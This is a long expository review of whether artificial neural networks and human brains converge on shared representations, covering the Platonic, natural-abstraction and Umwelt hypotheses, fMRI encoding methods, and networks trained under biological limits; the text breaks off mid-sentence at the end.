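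| Measure | What has to match | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement of the items | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The evidence for growing similarity in global geometry largely disappeared, but the evidence for growing similarity in which items are neighbours survived, although the distances between neighbours still differed across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. Two networks with the same overall geometry also have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold.

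Huh and colleagues based their main results on shared neighbours, so those results still hold after the correction, but the correction weakens their broader claim that networks converge on a single representation.

### How much detail do networks share?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, which may not be very close. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the number of neighbours at ten but searched for them in much larger collections. A vision network and a language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 items but 0.008 with 15 million, or less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million. Two vision networks, or two language models, stayed about as similar to each other when the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain the drop.

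Koepke and colleagues illustrate the reason with a photo of a car. In a small collection, the closest match for both networks may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the vision network's closest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. When they looked at the closest 1% in the larger collections too, agreement stayed stable. They concluded that the networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. On this view, the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is agreement about categories, which seems right for a collection of 1,024 assorted pictures.

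*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questioned the contrast between local and global agreement for a different reason. Counting neighbours depends only on which items are related, whereas the usual global measures also depend on distances. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items. For *n* items, each tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the fraction that the two networks share.

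They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differ:

*w* = exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / *t*)

Here *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the lengths of a link in the two networks, after rescaling, and *t* is the tolerance. If a link is 10% longer in one network, it counts as 0.91 of a full link when *t* is 1 but only 0.00007 when *t* is 0.01.

After the correction for chance, the networks still shared links, and better models generally shared more. As You and colleagues lowered the tolerance, the agreement weakened and depended less on ability, and the same happened when they applied the weights to shared neighbours. This suggests that the networks agree much more on relations than on distances, both among neighbours and across the whole collection. The tree is partly a local measure, though, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at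 least half of it.

Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still become more similar to vision networks. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off in recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. They measured how similar 21 language models were to a recent vision network and correlated this with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were shortened to about a tenth of their length, so length doesn't fully explain the higher correlation.

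Agreement didn't rise significantly with the models' scores on a maths test. Herbst and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on factual knowledge about the world, which pictures and text can both convey, and so doesn't measure general ability.

They also report that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language networks scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with text. Two networks of the same kind scored about 0.5. But these tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

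The choice of test items strongly affects the scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the trained network and the data it receives, so the networks' design and capacity alone probably can't explain the agreement. Agreement also doesn't establish that networks have found the truth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same reality, because both could have learned the same misleading correlation.

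### Natural abstractions

The agreement that remains could come mainly from the world or mainly from similarities between the networks. Under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, it comes mainly from the world. In a 2021 statement quoted on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, he proposes that what happens inside a system usually affects distant things only through a small amount of information, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries of that information. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions about its effects on other things.

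This is compatible with Wentworth's 2019 doubts about shared primitives. A brain and an AI could both have a concept of temperature but build it from different parts.

Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argued that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. He imagined a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. The player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. At the end, the player gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half.

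A program with plenty of memory can store separate instructions for all 36 pixels and play perfectly without a concept of halves. A program that has to be short will probably use "top half" and "bottom half". If the goal is instead white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle, a short program will use "rim" and "middle". The grid is the same each time, so the difference comes from the memory limit and the goal. Harwood counts size, memory and processing speed among the constraints that systems must share, which would make hardware important.

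A defender of the hypothesis answered in the comments that systems don't need similar goals or constraints to converge, but they do need to be capable of a wide range of tasks. The defender said that if such systems failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed, this would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. A capable system could in theory simulate every particle instead of using natural abstractions, but it would need exponentially more computation. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

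Another commenter pointed out that if players with the two different goals shared a board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. This answers the example well, though it works because each player is now part of the world the other has to predict.

The defender's version covers both brains and chips, but it's hard to test at present because if two systems fail to converge, one can always say that they aren't capable enough yet. The defender's more testable prediction is that even limited systems should choose from a discrete set of abstractions rather than a continuous range.

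### Convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a LessWrong post, makes the weaker claim that learners under similar pressures may arrive at the same abstraction and then diverge if their design or training changes. It bases this on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both have to swim fast, but this shape depends on having a spine. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no spine and look quite different.

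According to the post, some of these pressures are universal. Computation uses resources in any physical system, so every such system benefits from good compression. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10²⁵ numbers, but describing it as one object often takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. This argument applies to neurons as well as chips, and it makes shared concepts of objects and arithmetic plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a brain and a network will draw the boundaries of "apple" in the same place.

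The post's main example comes from adversarial attacks on image classifiers. A person and an ordinary classifier agree about most photographs of apples, but an attack can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster while the person still sees an apple. Their concepts of an apple therefore match on most natural photographs but differ on images designed to fool the classifier.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to make classifiers harder to fool by giving them each image at several resolutions. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), their method shrinks the image to each resolution, adds noise, enlarges it to its original size and adds noise again. The classifier receives all the versions together, and the method combines predictions from several of the classifier's layers.

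The changes that fool such a classifier are much easier for people to understand. An attack turns a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. It turns an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring the elephant green and adding spikes. The post concludes that photographs from the internet can produce human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if the classifier's design makes it consistent across scales.

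The images support this conclusion, but they don't show that the match with human concepts is secure. Other researchers have reported that better-designed attacks still defeat the method. The classifiers ran on ordinary chips, so the example suggests that changes in design and input could remove a difference between brains and networks without any change of hardware.

Some commenters found it hard to distinguish this hypothesis from the natural abstraction hypothesis. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are more or less universal. If so, capable learners will converge on the same abstractions, and it makes little difference whether we attribute this to the world or to the pressures. The post's answer is that convergence among similar learners doesn't show what very different learners would do.

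If abstractions are natural, systems with different designs and goals should agree more as they become more capable. If abstractions are only convergent, a new design or strong optimisation may make those systems disagree again. The toaster image looks like evidence for the second hypothesis, but it doesn't refute the first, because an image classifier isn't a generally capable system.

The post is more broadly concerned with the concept of goodness. If goodness is a natural abstraction, a capable AI that learns from people should acquire something close to the human concept. If goodness is only convergent, the AI and people might agree in ordinary cases but disagree in unusual ones that a powerful AI could seek out. The commenter who doubted the distinction guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction.

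### Overlapping worlds

Bosch and colleagues, who proposed the Umwelt representation hypothesis, also treat the differences between systems as evidence. An Umwelt is the part of the world that an organism can sense, understand and act on. A bee's Umwelt includes the ultraviolet patterns on flowers but excludes red. Under the hypothesis, systems share representations only as far as they share constraints, which include their senses, bodies, goals, training data, energy supply and wiring. Some representations may still be very widespread. For example, vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal that a solid object is in the way.

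Bosch and colleagues argue that if every system were converging on one ideal representation, the remaining differences should be random errors. They point out that many differences are systematic. For instance, most ordinary image classifiers rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape.

This argument is weaker than it looks because Huh and colleagues limited their claim to systems that do many tasks well, and they accepted that systems with different information may differ. The differences between bees and people are therefore compatible with their Platonic hypothesis. Classifiers' reliance on texture is a fairer counterexample, but many of those classifiers learned only to label photographs. Bosch and colleagues also expect that a bee with a larger brain and more data still wouldn't develop human representations. If they are right, that would count against the Platonic hypothesis,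 but nobody has tested their prediction.

Their argument about which systems researchers have compared is stronger. Vision networks learn from photographs people took of human surroundings, often with labels people chose, and language models learn from human writing. Bosch and colleagues say that all these networks share a "human-centric" Umwelt. The LessWrong essay *An Ontology of Representations* similarly argues that AI systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories. Agreement between these networks can't show whether a system with different senses or interests would also agree.

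### Would different hardware matter?

The four hypotheses make different predictions about a capable system that runs on unfamiliar hardware:

| Hypothesis | Why systems agree | Prediction for different hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic representation | They model the same reality | It will converge if it has enough data, tasks and capacity |
| Natural abstraction | The world favours certain summaries | It will use the same summaries if it is generally capable |
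| Convergent abstraction | They learn under similar pressures | It will agree unless the hardware changes a pressure that matters |
| Umwelt representation | Their constraints overlap | It will differ systematically where its constraints differ |

Vision and language networks are trained on different data, so comparing them tests whether data matter. But comparing them can't show which of these predictions is right, because all the networks ran on digital chips and learned by backpropagation, and few had anything like the brain's limits on energy or wiring.

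A better test would compare a brain and a network that have had similar experience and tasks, and check whether their representations match in detail as well as in broad categories. A match only in broad categories wouldn't be enough to show that the brain's hardware causes the differences in detail, since two artificial networks also differ in detail when one learns from pictures and the other from text.

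## Artificial networks compared with recordings from human brains

To find out whether hardware matters, researchers have to compare networks with brains, usually by showing both the same pictures or sentences. Networks often predict the brain recordings well. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calls the similarity "astonishing", because one system is a computer program and the other is "a bunch of biological goo". According to the article, many scientists conclude that the low-level parts, whether cells or logic gates, hardly matter.

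### From a brain scan to a score

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby cells. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives one number per voxel at each moment. A typical comparison then has five steps:

1. A person in the scanner looks at photographs or listens to a story, and the researchers run the network on the same photographs or on a transcript of the story.
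2. The researchers allow for the delay in the blood. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, read the signal 5.5 seconds after each photograph appeared.
3. For each voxel, a program finds the weighted sum of the network's activity that best fits the recordings.
4. The program uses these weights to predict the voxel's response to photographs or stories that it didn't use for fitting. The score is the correlation between prediction and recording.
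5. Many studies divide the score by a ceiling, an estimate of what a perfect model could achieve with such noisy recordings.

The third step usually uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that

minimise Σ (*y*(*i*) − Σ *wⱼ* *xⱼ*(*i*))² + λ Σ *wⱼ*²

Here *y*(*i*) is the voxel's response to stimulus *i*, *xⱼ*(*i*) is the activity of the network's unit *j*, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. The penalty is necessary because there are often more weights than data points. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used the network's activity at four delays to fit brain recordings of people listening to stories. A model with 2,048 units per layer has 8,192 weights for every voxel, but there were only 3,737 time points to fit. Without a penalty, the weights could fit all of these points exactly and still fail to predict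 responses to new stimuli.

A score can look low until it is compared with the ceiling. Suppose two recordings of a voxel, taken while the same person sees the same photographs twice, have a correlation of 0.25. The other 75% of the variance is noise, so a perfect model would reach a correlation of only √0.25, or 0.5. A network that scores 0.4 reaches 80% of that maximum. It explains 0.16 of the variance out of a possible 0.25, or 64%. Papers differ in which of the two percentages they report.

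Oota and colleagues estimate the ceiling from how well other people's recordings predict a given person's. If that person's brain also responds reliably in ways that other people's don't, the ceiling is too low and the network looks better than it is.

### 630 models and one set of photographs

The largest comparison so far uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people in a powerful scanner each saw up to 10,000 photographs, most of them several times. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared brain recordings from four of these people with 594 vision networks and 36 language models. The vision networks were given the photographs, and the language models a caption and an instruction to consider the image it described.

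Shen and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a form of representational similarity, instead of fitting a linear map. They divided the cortex into 180 regions and averaged each model's scores in the nine regions (5%) that matched it best.

Models that did better at their own tasks tended to have higher brain scores. For language models, the brain score had a correlation of 0.89 with a combined score on reasoning and knowledge tests. For vision networks, it had a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy on ImageNet (a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object).

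These correlations measure how consistently the match between models and brains rises with performance, not how close the match is. If the brain score went from 0.20 in the worst language model to 0.22 in the best, the correlation with performance could still be 0.89. The relationship was also looser for vision than it looks from the two figures, because a correlation of 0.53 means that performance accounts for only 28% of the variation in brain score between networks, compared with 79% for 0.89. In both groups, the brain score rose more slowly at higher levels of performance.

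Because the people were looking at photographs, the language result concerns the meaning of visual scenes rather than how brains process language. The 2026 conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* states this additional limitation in its abstract.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, used the same dataset to compare 37 models with the brain by representational similarity, and found that the match can be limited to some regions. Language models trained to predict the next word did better than vision networks at matching a region at the side of the brain that responds to people, animals and movement. But the language models scored near zero or negative in the early visual areas and in a region on the underside of the brain that represents the layout of scenes. A failure of this kind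 would not be visible in Shen and colleagues' average of the nine best regions.

The match also depended little on the later layers. A language model's score at its first layer almost perfectly predicted the score at which it leveled off (a correlation of 0.97). Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that the models may match the brain mainly through the concepts in a caption, such as "dog" and "beach", rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

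Shen and colleagues also followed several models through training. The vision networks reached about 85% of their final brain score after a fifth of their training. The language models' brain scores settled after about a tenth, when their performance on two tests was only around halfway to its final level. The 2025 preprint suggests that brain-like representations may be a "necessary stepping stone" to ability. The conference version adds a statistical test in which past brain scores predicted later performance better than past performance predicted later brain scores, but it calls the representations only an early correlate of learning. The weaker wording is better supported, because many things change early in training, and a network could learn the common concepts first without needing to resemble the brain to learn the rest.

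Shen and colleagues describe no noise ceiling and no correction for chance, so the networks' width may have inflated some of the CKA scores. This is less of a concern because they ranked the models similarly when they counted shared neighbours instead.

### Sentences on which the models disagree

In 2021, Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues collected earlier brain recordings of people reading or listening to sentences and fitted dozens of language models to them. GPT-2, an early relative of ChatGPT, matched the recordings especially well. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the best models account for nearly 100% of the variance that is not due to noise.

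Two of Fedorenko's students then altered the sentences given to the model but not those given to the people. According to The Transmitter, dropping "the" or swapping neighbouring words hardly affected the match between the model and the brain recordings, but exchanging the noun and the verb, as in "the quick brown jump foxed over the lazy dogs", reduced it a lot. That sentence keeps the original grammatical structure, so the match must depend largely on the meanings of words.

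Eghbal Hosseini, Fedorenko and colleagues next wanted to find out which model was most like the brain. A sentence that all the models represent in the same way can't distinguish between them, so the team searched for sentences that the models represented differently and recorded people's responses to them. They found plenty, but none of the models predicted the responses well.

Hosseini then made a second set of sentences, which the models represented alike. Brain responses to these sentences did match the models. In a 2024 preprint, the team reports the same pattern for pictures: vision networks predicted brain responses better for pictures on which the networks agreed. The team attributes the match to "universality", meaning that brains and good networks arrive at the same representations. On this view, each model has a core of representations that it shares with the other models and the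 brain, along with some features of its own.

For vision, Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, looked for the shared core directly. They split each network's activity into separate dimensions and tested how well each of *m* other networks could predict a given dimension *d*:

universality of *d* = median(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *rₘ*)

A dimension that every other network can predict scores close to 1. The dimensions with high scores were also the most similar to the human brain. Chen and Bonner could reduce a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

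Ten dimensions are very few for a network with thousands of units, so a high similarity score leaves most of the network's activity untested. The small number also fits the evidence that vision networks and language models share broad categories but not fine detail.

The agreement on these dimensions may come from the structure of the world, but under the Umwelt hypothesis it comes from training data made by people. Neither experiment included a network trained on very different data, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

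### Size, data and multimodal training

If the Platonic hypothesis is right, larger networks should match the brain better. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that the evidence supports this prediction on the whole. Several of the studies found that the match improves with size. But larger models also have more units, which give the linear map more inputs for predicting brain activity. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones that had the same design and number of units, and the advantage of size shrank or even reversed.

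More recent tests suggest that larger models match brain recordings better only up to a certain size. Oota and colleagues compared models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) on recordings of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.07 as a share of the ceiling, and it did no worse than the 14-billion-parameter model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also found no consistent gain between about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, in recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French.

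Oota and colleagues then compressed the models, in some cases by storing each weight with far fewer bits. Most methods left the brain score almost unchanged, though one, GPTQ, consistently lowered it. Removing the smallest 10 to 25% of the weights also did little harm. This suggests whatever the score measures doesn't require the high precision of digital arithmetic. But after compression, linear probes recovered less information about grammar and the links between sentences. A brain score can therefore stay the same while a model loses linguistic information that people presumably have.

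In vision, Raugel and colleagues trained their own versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabelled pictures, so they could change one factor at a time. The correlation with the recordings, averaged across the cortex, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. In the best voxel, it reached 0.45. Size made a consistent but small difference. A network with 21 million parameters scored 0.096, and one with 1.1 billion, about 50 times as many, scored 0.107.

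The researchers also trained three copies of one network design on 10 million pictures each. They used ordinary photographs for one copy, satellite images for another, and microscope images of cells for the third. The type of picture affected how closely the networks matched the brain recordings, and the closest matches came from large networks with the most training on photographs of human surroundings. Since the copies shared a design and ran on similar hardware, data alone can change how closely a network resembles a brain.

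The networks came to resemble the early visual areas first and needed much more training to resemble the prefrontal cortex. The representations they learned last matched the areas that grow most between infancy and adulthood. Raugel and colleagues compare this order with human development, although children, unlike the networks, don't learn from a billion shuffled photographs.

The evidence so far is weak that multimodal models, which learn from several kinds of data such as pictures, sound and text, predict brain responses better than models trained on one kind. They might be expected to, because the brain also combines the senses. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision networks with the Natural Scenes data. When they held other factors constant, networks trained to match pictures with captions predicted brain responses about as well as networks trained on pictures alone.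 The choice of training pictures made a larger difference.

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compared seven multimodal models and found that they predicted activity well or badly in nearly the same parts of the cortex. The average rank correlation between two models' maps of prediction accuracy was 0.987. Some of this agreement may come from the recordings, since every model will do badly where the signal is noisy. The comparison included only multimodal models, so it can't show that multimodal training helped.

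### Matching one brain to another

If a shared geometry exists, different people's brains should also share it. Researchers normally align two people's brain data by showing both the same pictures. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (May 2026), Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla tried to align data from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset without using any picture that two of them had both seen.

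For each person, a program first learned to summarise the fMRI response to a picture in a way that stayed the same when the picture appeared again. This gave every person a cloud of points, one for each picture. The program then grouped the points in each cloud and looked for groups whose distances from each other matched between people. If food is close to kitchens and far from aeroplanes in one person's cloud, three groups with the same spacing in another person's cloud probably represent the same things. The program then aligned the clouds using only rotations and reflections, which leave all distances unchanged, so it couldn't force a match by stretching the data.

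The test used 515 pictures that everyone had seen and that the program had not learned from. It took one person's response to a picture and ranked the other person's 515 responses by how close they were:

| Method | Right picture ranked first | Average rank of the right picture |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.2% | 258 |
| Simplified fMRI data, not lined up | 0.7% | 189 |
| Both people's data mapped to the same vision network | 44–48% | 5.5–7.0 |
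| Rotation learned without shared pictures | 78% | 2.7 |
| Rotation learned from shared pictures | 88% | 1.7 |

This result is stronger evidence of common geometry than a fitted linear map would be. It also fits *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), which found shared representations in people whose cortical layouts differ. But all eight people have human brains and saw the same general kind of photograph, so the experiment supports a Platonic geometry among people without testing whether artificial systems have the same geometry. The third row is closer to that question, because it shows that a vision network can serve as an intermediate step in mapping one brain's responses to another's, though with more errors than a direct rotation.

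### Does a good prediction mean a shared mechanism?

The most general objection is that the linear map can mix thousands of units in any proportion, so very different networks can predict the same voxel. Conwell and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses about equally well despite their different designs. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only to predict fMRI responses predicted the responses to new images about as well as the best networks trained on other tasks. The paper warns that prediction often reveals little about the brain's representations.

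The map isn't flexible enough to make every network score well, though. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reported in 2021 that trained networks did much better than the same design with random weights, and that a network trained on a broad range of pictures beat one trained only on faces. So a high score shows that a network has learned something relevant, but not that it computes it the way the brain does.

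A stricter measure would also compare individual units. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that the popular methods ignore what single neurons are tuned to. Their preprint reports that brains and trained networks favour some of the same tunings, in both vision and hearing. If that holds up, part of the match remains under a test that doesn't allow arbitrary mixing of units.

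Another problem is that the held-out pictures usually resemble the ones used for fitting. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* tested 38 vision networks on other kinds of images. A network's accuracy at recognising objects in unusual images did not indicate how well it predicted neurons' responses to those images.

For language, some of the match arises simply because brain recordings change slowly, so two sentences from the same passage tend to produce similar responses whatever they mean. If one sentence is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, a map can use this similarity to predict the neighbour's response. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed three of the datasets behind the 2021 result. When they divided the sentences at random, as the earlier work had done, a crude measure of closeness in time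 predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

They then kept neighbouring sentences together. In the dataset they studied most closely, sentence length and position in the passage fully accounted for the untrained model's success. Those two features and a fixed code for each word accounted for most of the trained model's success, and the model's representation of context added only a little.

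This is a serious objection to the claim that language models account for nearly all the explainable variance, but it doesn't remove the match altogether. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva that controlled for information about single words and for how well models predict the next word. Some match remained in the language regions. There is also a sign that the largest models process sentences less like people. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, and one can estimate this from a model by the word's surprisal:

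surprisal = −log₂ *P*(word | earlier words)

Less probable words have higher surprisal: 1 bit for a word with a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits for one with a probability of 1/8. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, surprisal from larger models fits human reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones. One explanation is that larger models are trained on so much text that they easily predict rare words that still slow people down.

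### Better classifiers, texture and shape

In vision, the link between a network's ability and its resemblance to the brain seems to weaken among the most capable networks. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally predicted the brain better, but that the relationship became weak above 70% accuracy. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks had become worse models of the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf then tested over 600 networks trained under controlled conditions, and found that larger networks continued to match behaviour better even after their match with neural recordings levelled off.

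Shen and colleagues disagree because they found that brain scores kept rising even among the most accurate networks, although their curve flattens. However, they used a different measure and a different kind of recording, and they compared ready-made networks that differ in many ways at once. The gains that Raugel and colleagues found with size are small enough to fit either view.

The same image can lead people and networks to different answers, too. In a well-known experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted the answers that followed one or the other:

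| Who classified the pictures | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles | 81% |

ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is also one of the best networks in the 2021 comparison with category-selective brain regions, where several networks scored above 0.8. So a network can predict those regions' responses very well and still use different information to classify objects. The comparison uses responses to ordinary photographs, in which cat shapes and cat fur appear together, so the linear map can use whichever of the two the network represents.

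The third row suggests this difference between brains and networks isn't fixed. The repainted pictures made texture useless as a clue, so the same network design relied on shape instead. Scale can also reduce the difference. In 2023 Google researchers reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.

### What the scanner cannot see

A voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset is 1.8 mm on each side. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons in roughly half a litre of tissue, so a voxel filled with cortex contains somewhat under 200,000 neurons, whose activity the scanner combines into one number.

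That number can hide the differences that hardware would be most likely to cause. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 neurons in one brain fire 40 times a second and the others are silent, while in another brain all 100,000 fire 0.4 times a second. Both produce 40,000 spikes a second and might give much the same fMRI signal, but only the first uses a sparse code. fMRI also cannot show whether a spike failed to cross a synapse, or how many cells together represent one quantity.

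Timing is just as hard to see with fMRI. In the 5.5 seconds before Raugel and colleagues read the signal, an average neuron fires about 22 times, and signals can travel back and forth between brain areas many times. The brain's language areas seem to have many of these feedback loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. An fMRI study can find the same information in both without showing that the brain used loops to get it.

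Raugel and colleagues also used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head and is fast enough to follow these events. The network's activity began to predict the brain's about 70 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The network's first layers best matched the earliest responses, and its last layers best matched the latest. At four spikes a second, most neurons would not have fired even once in 70 milliseconds, so the first match must come from the combined activity of many cells, which MEG can't separate.

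*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision networks with recordings from electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, which measure neural activity at a finer scale than fMRI. Networks whose dimensions were more universal also predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 across networks. The link between universality and the brain is therefore not just a product of fMRI's coarse resolution. However, the electrodes still picked up several neurons at a time, and the comparison again used a fitted linear map.

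## Artificial networks trained under the brain's physical limits

The most direct way to test whether hardware shapes a code is to add one of the brain's physical limits to an artificial network while keeping the data and task the same. Lindsey and colleagues did this by narrowing the optic nerve in their model of vision. Other researchers have limited a network's firing, energy use or wiring. These networks still run on ordinary chips, so the experiments test the effect of a limit, not of living cells.

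It helps to separate three aspects of a code: the information that all the units carry together (its content), the quantities that single units respond to (its axes), and where those units are located (its layout).

### Why a task leaves the axes open

Suppose a network has to keep track of two independent quantities, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. The obvious code has one unit for each. But two units could also carry the mixtures

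*u* = (*x* + *y*) / √2 and *v* = (*y* − *x*) / √2

This rotates the space of possible activity by 45 degrees. If *x* is 0.2 and *y* is 0.8, then *u* is 0.71 and *v* is 0.42. The next layer can still recover both quantities, since (*u* − *v*) / √2 is 0.2 and (*u* + *v*) / √2 is 0.8. The same works for any number of units. If the next layer multiplies the activity *z* by a table of weights *W*, then for any rotation *R*

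(*W* *R*⁻¹)(*R* *z*) = *W* *z*

so a network can rotate its code and adjust the readout without changing its output.

Most tools for comparing two systems don't detect such a rotation, which changes only the tuning of single units. A linear map can compensate for the rotation by adjusting its weights, and representational similarity depends only on distances, which a rotation preserves.

Whittington and Dorrell call such freedoms symmetries and argue that a few biological details remove them. Scale is another example, because a network can halve its activity and double the weights applied to it. A penalty on both firing and connections removes that freedom. But an energy penalty alone may not determine the axes. If the penalty is the sum of the squared activities, it is the same for the two codes above, since 0.2² + 0.8² and 0.71² + 0.42² are both 0.68.

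### What non-negative firing changes

A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, but *v* is negative whenever *x* is larger than *y*. A neuron can carry *v* only if it adds a baseline of 0.71, which lifts the lowest possible value to zero. This makes the mixed code more expensive. If *x* and *y* are uniform between 0 and 1, the average costs are:

| Code | First cell | Second cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
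| One cell per quantity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 45° mixture with a baseline | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.17 |

Both codes have the same content, but the mixture needs 75% more energy.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that the quantities are independent, that each has variance σ² and ranges from −*a* to *a*, and that every cell's activity is a weighted sum of them plus a baseline. They also fixed the total variance of the cells at *C*, so that the network couldn't save energy by falling silent. The lowest possible cost is then

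(1 + *a*²/σ²) *C* + *a*² Σ |*Mⱼₖ*| |*Mⱼₗ*|

where *Mⱼₖ* is the weight of quantity *k* in cell *j*, and the sum covers every cell and every ordered pair of different quantities. The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if each cell responds to at most one quantity. In the example, *a* is 0.5, σ² is 1/12 and *C* is 1/6, so the first term is 0.67 and the mixture adds 0.5.

AI researchers call a code disentangled if each unit responds to one underlying quantity. Whittington and colleagues trained small networks on inputs that mixed six independent quantities. The networks learned disentangled codes when their activity was non-negative and training penalised both activity and weights. When any one of these three conditions was removed, units still responded to several quantities, and a penalty that only favoured sparse activity didn't separate them either. When the inputs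 were a nonlinear function of the quantities, only the later layers became disentangled.

The theorem is narrower than in its first version. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, Whittington and colleagues added the condition that the code must be linear. They also gave a nonlinear counterexample that uses two cells for each mixture, one that fires when the mixture is positive and one that fires when it is negative. Neither cell needs a baseline, so the mixed code's penalty is 0.67, compared with 1.33 for the best linear code with equally strong readout weights.

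A code with two such cells for each unmixed quantity would also have an energy use of 0.67, because the squared activities in each pair add up to the square of the quantity. Minimising energy use then no longer favours any particular axes. This matters for brains because the retina's ON and OFF cells divide signals in roughly this way. The experiments with nonlinear networks still suggest that the limits favour separate cells, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

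### When mixed cells are cheaper

Many neurons respond to mixtures of quantities. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that when mixing uses less energy than encoding each quantity in separate neurons depends on whether the quantities can reach their lowest values at the same time.

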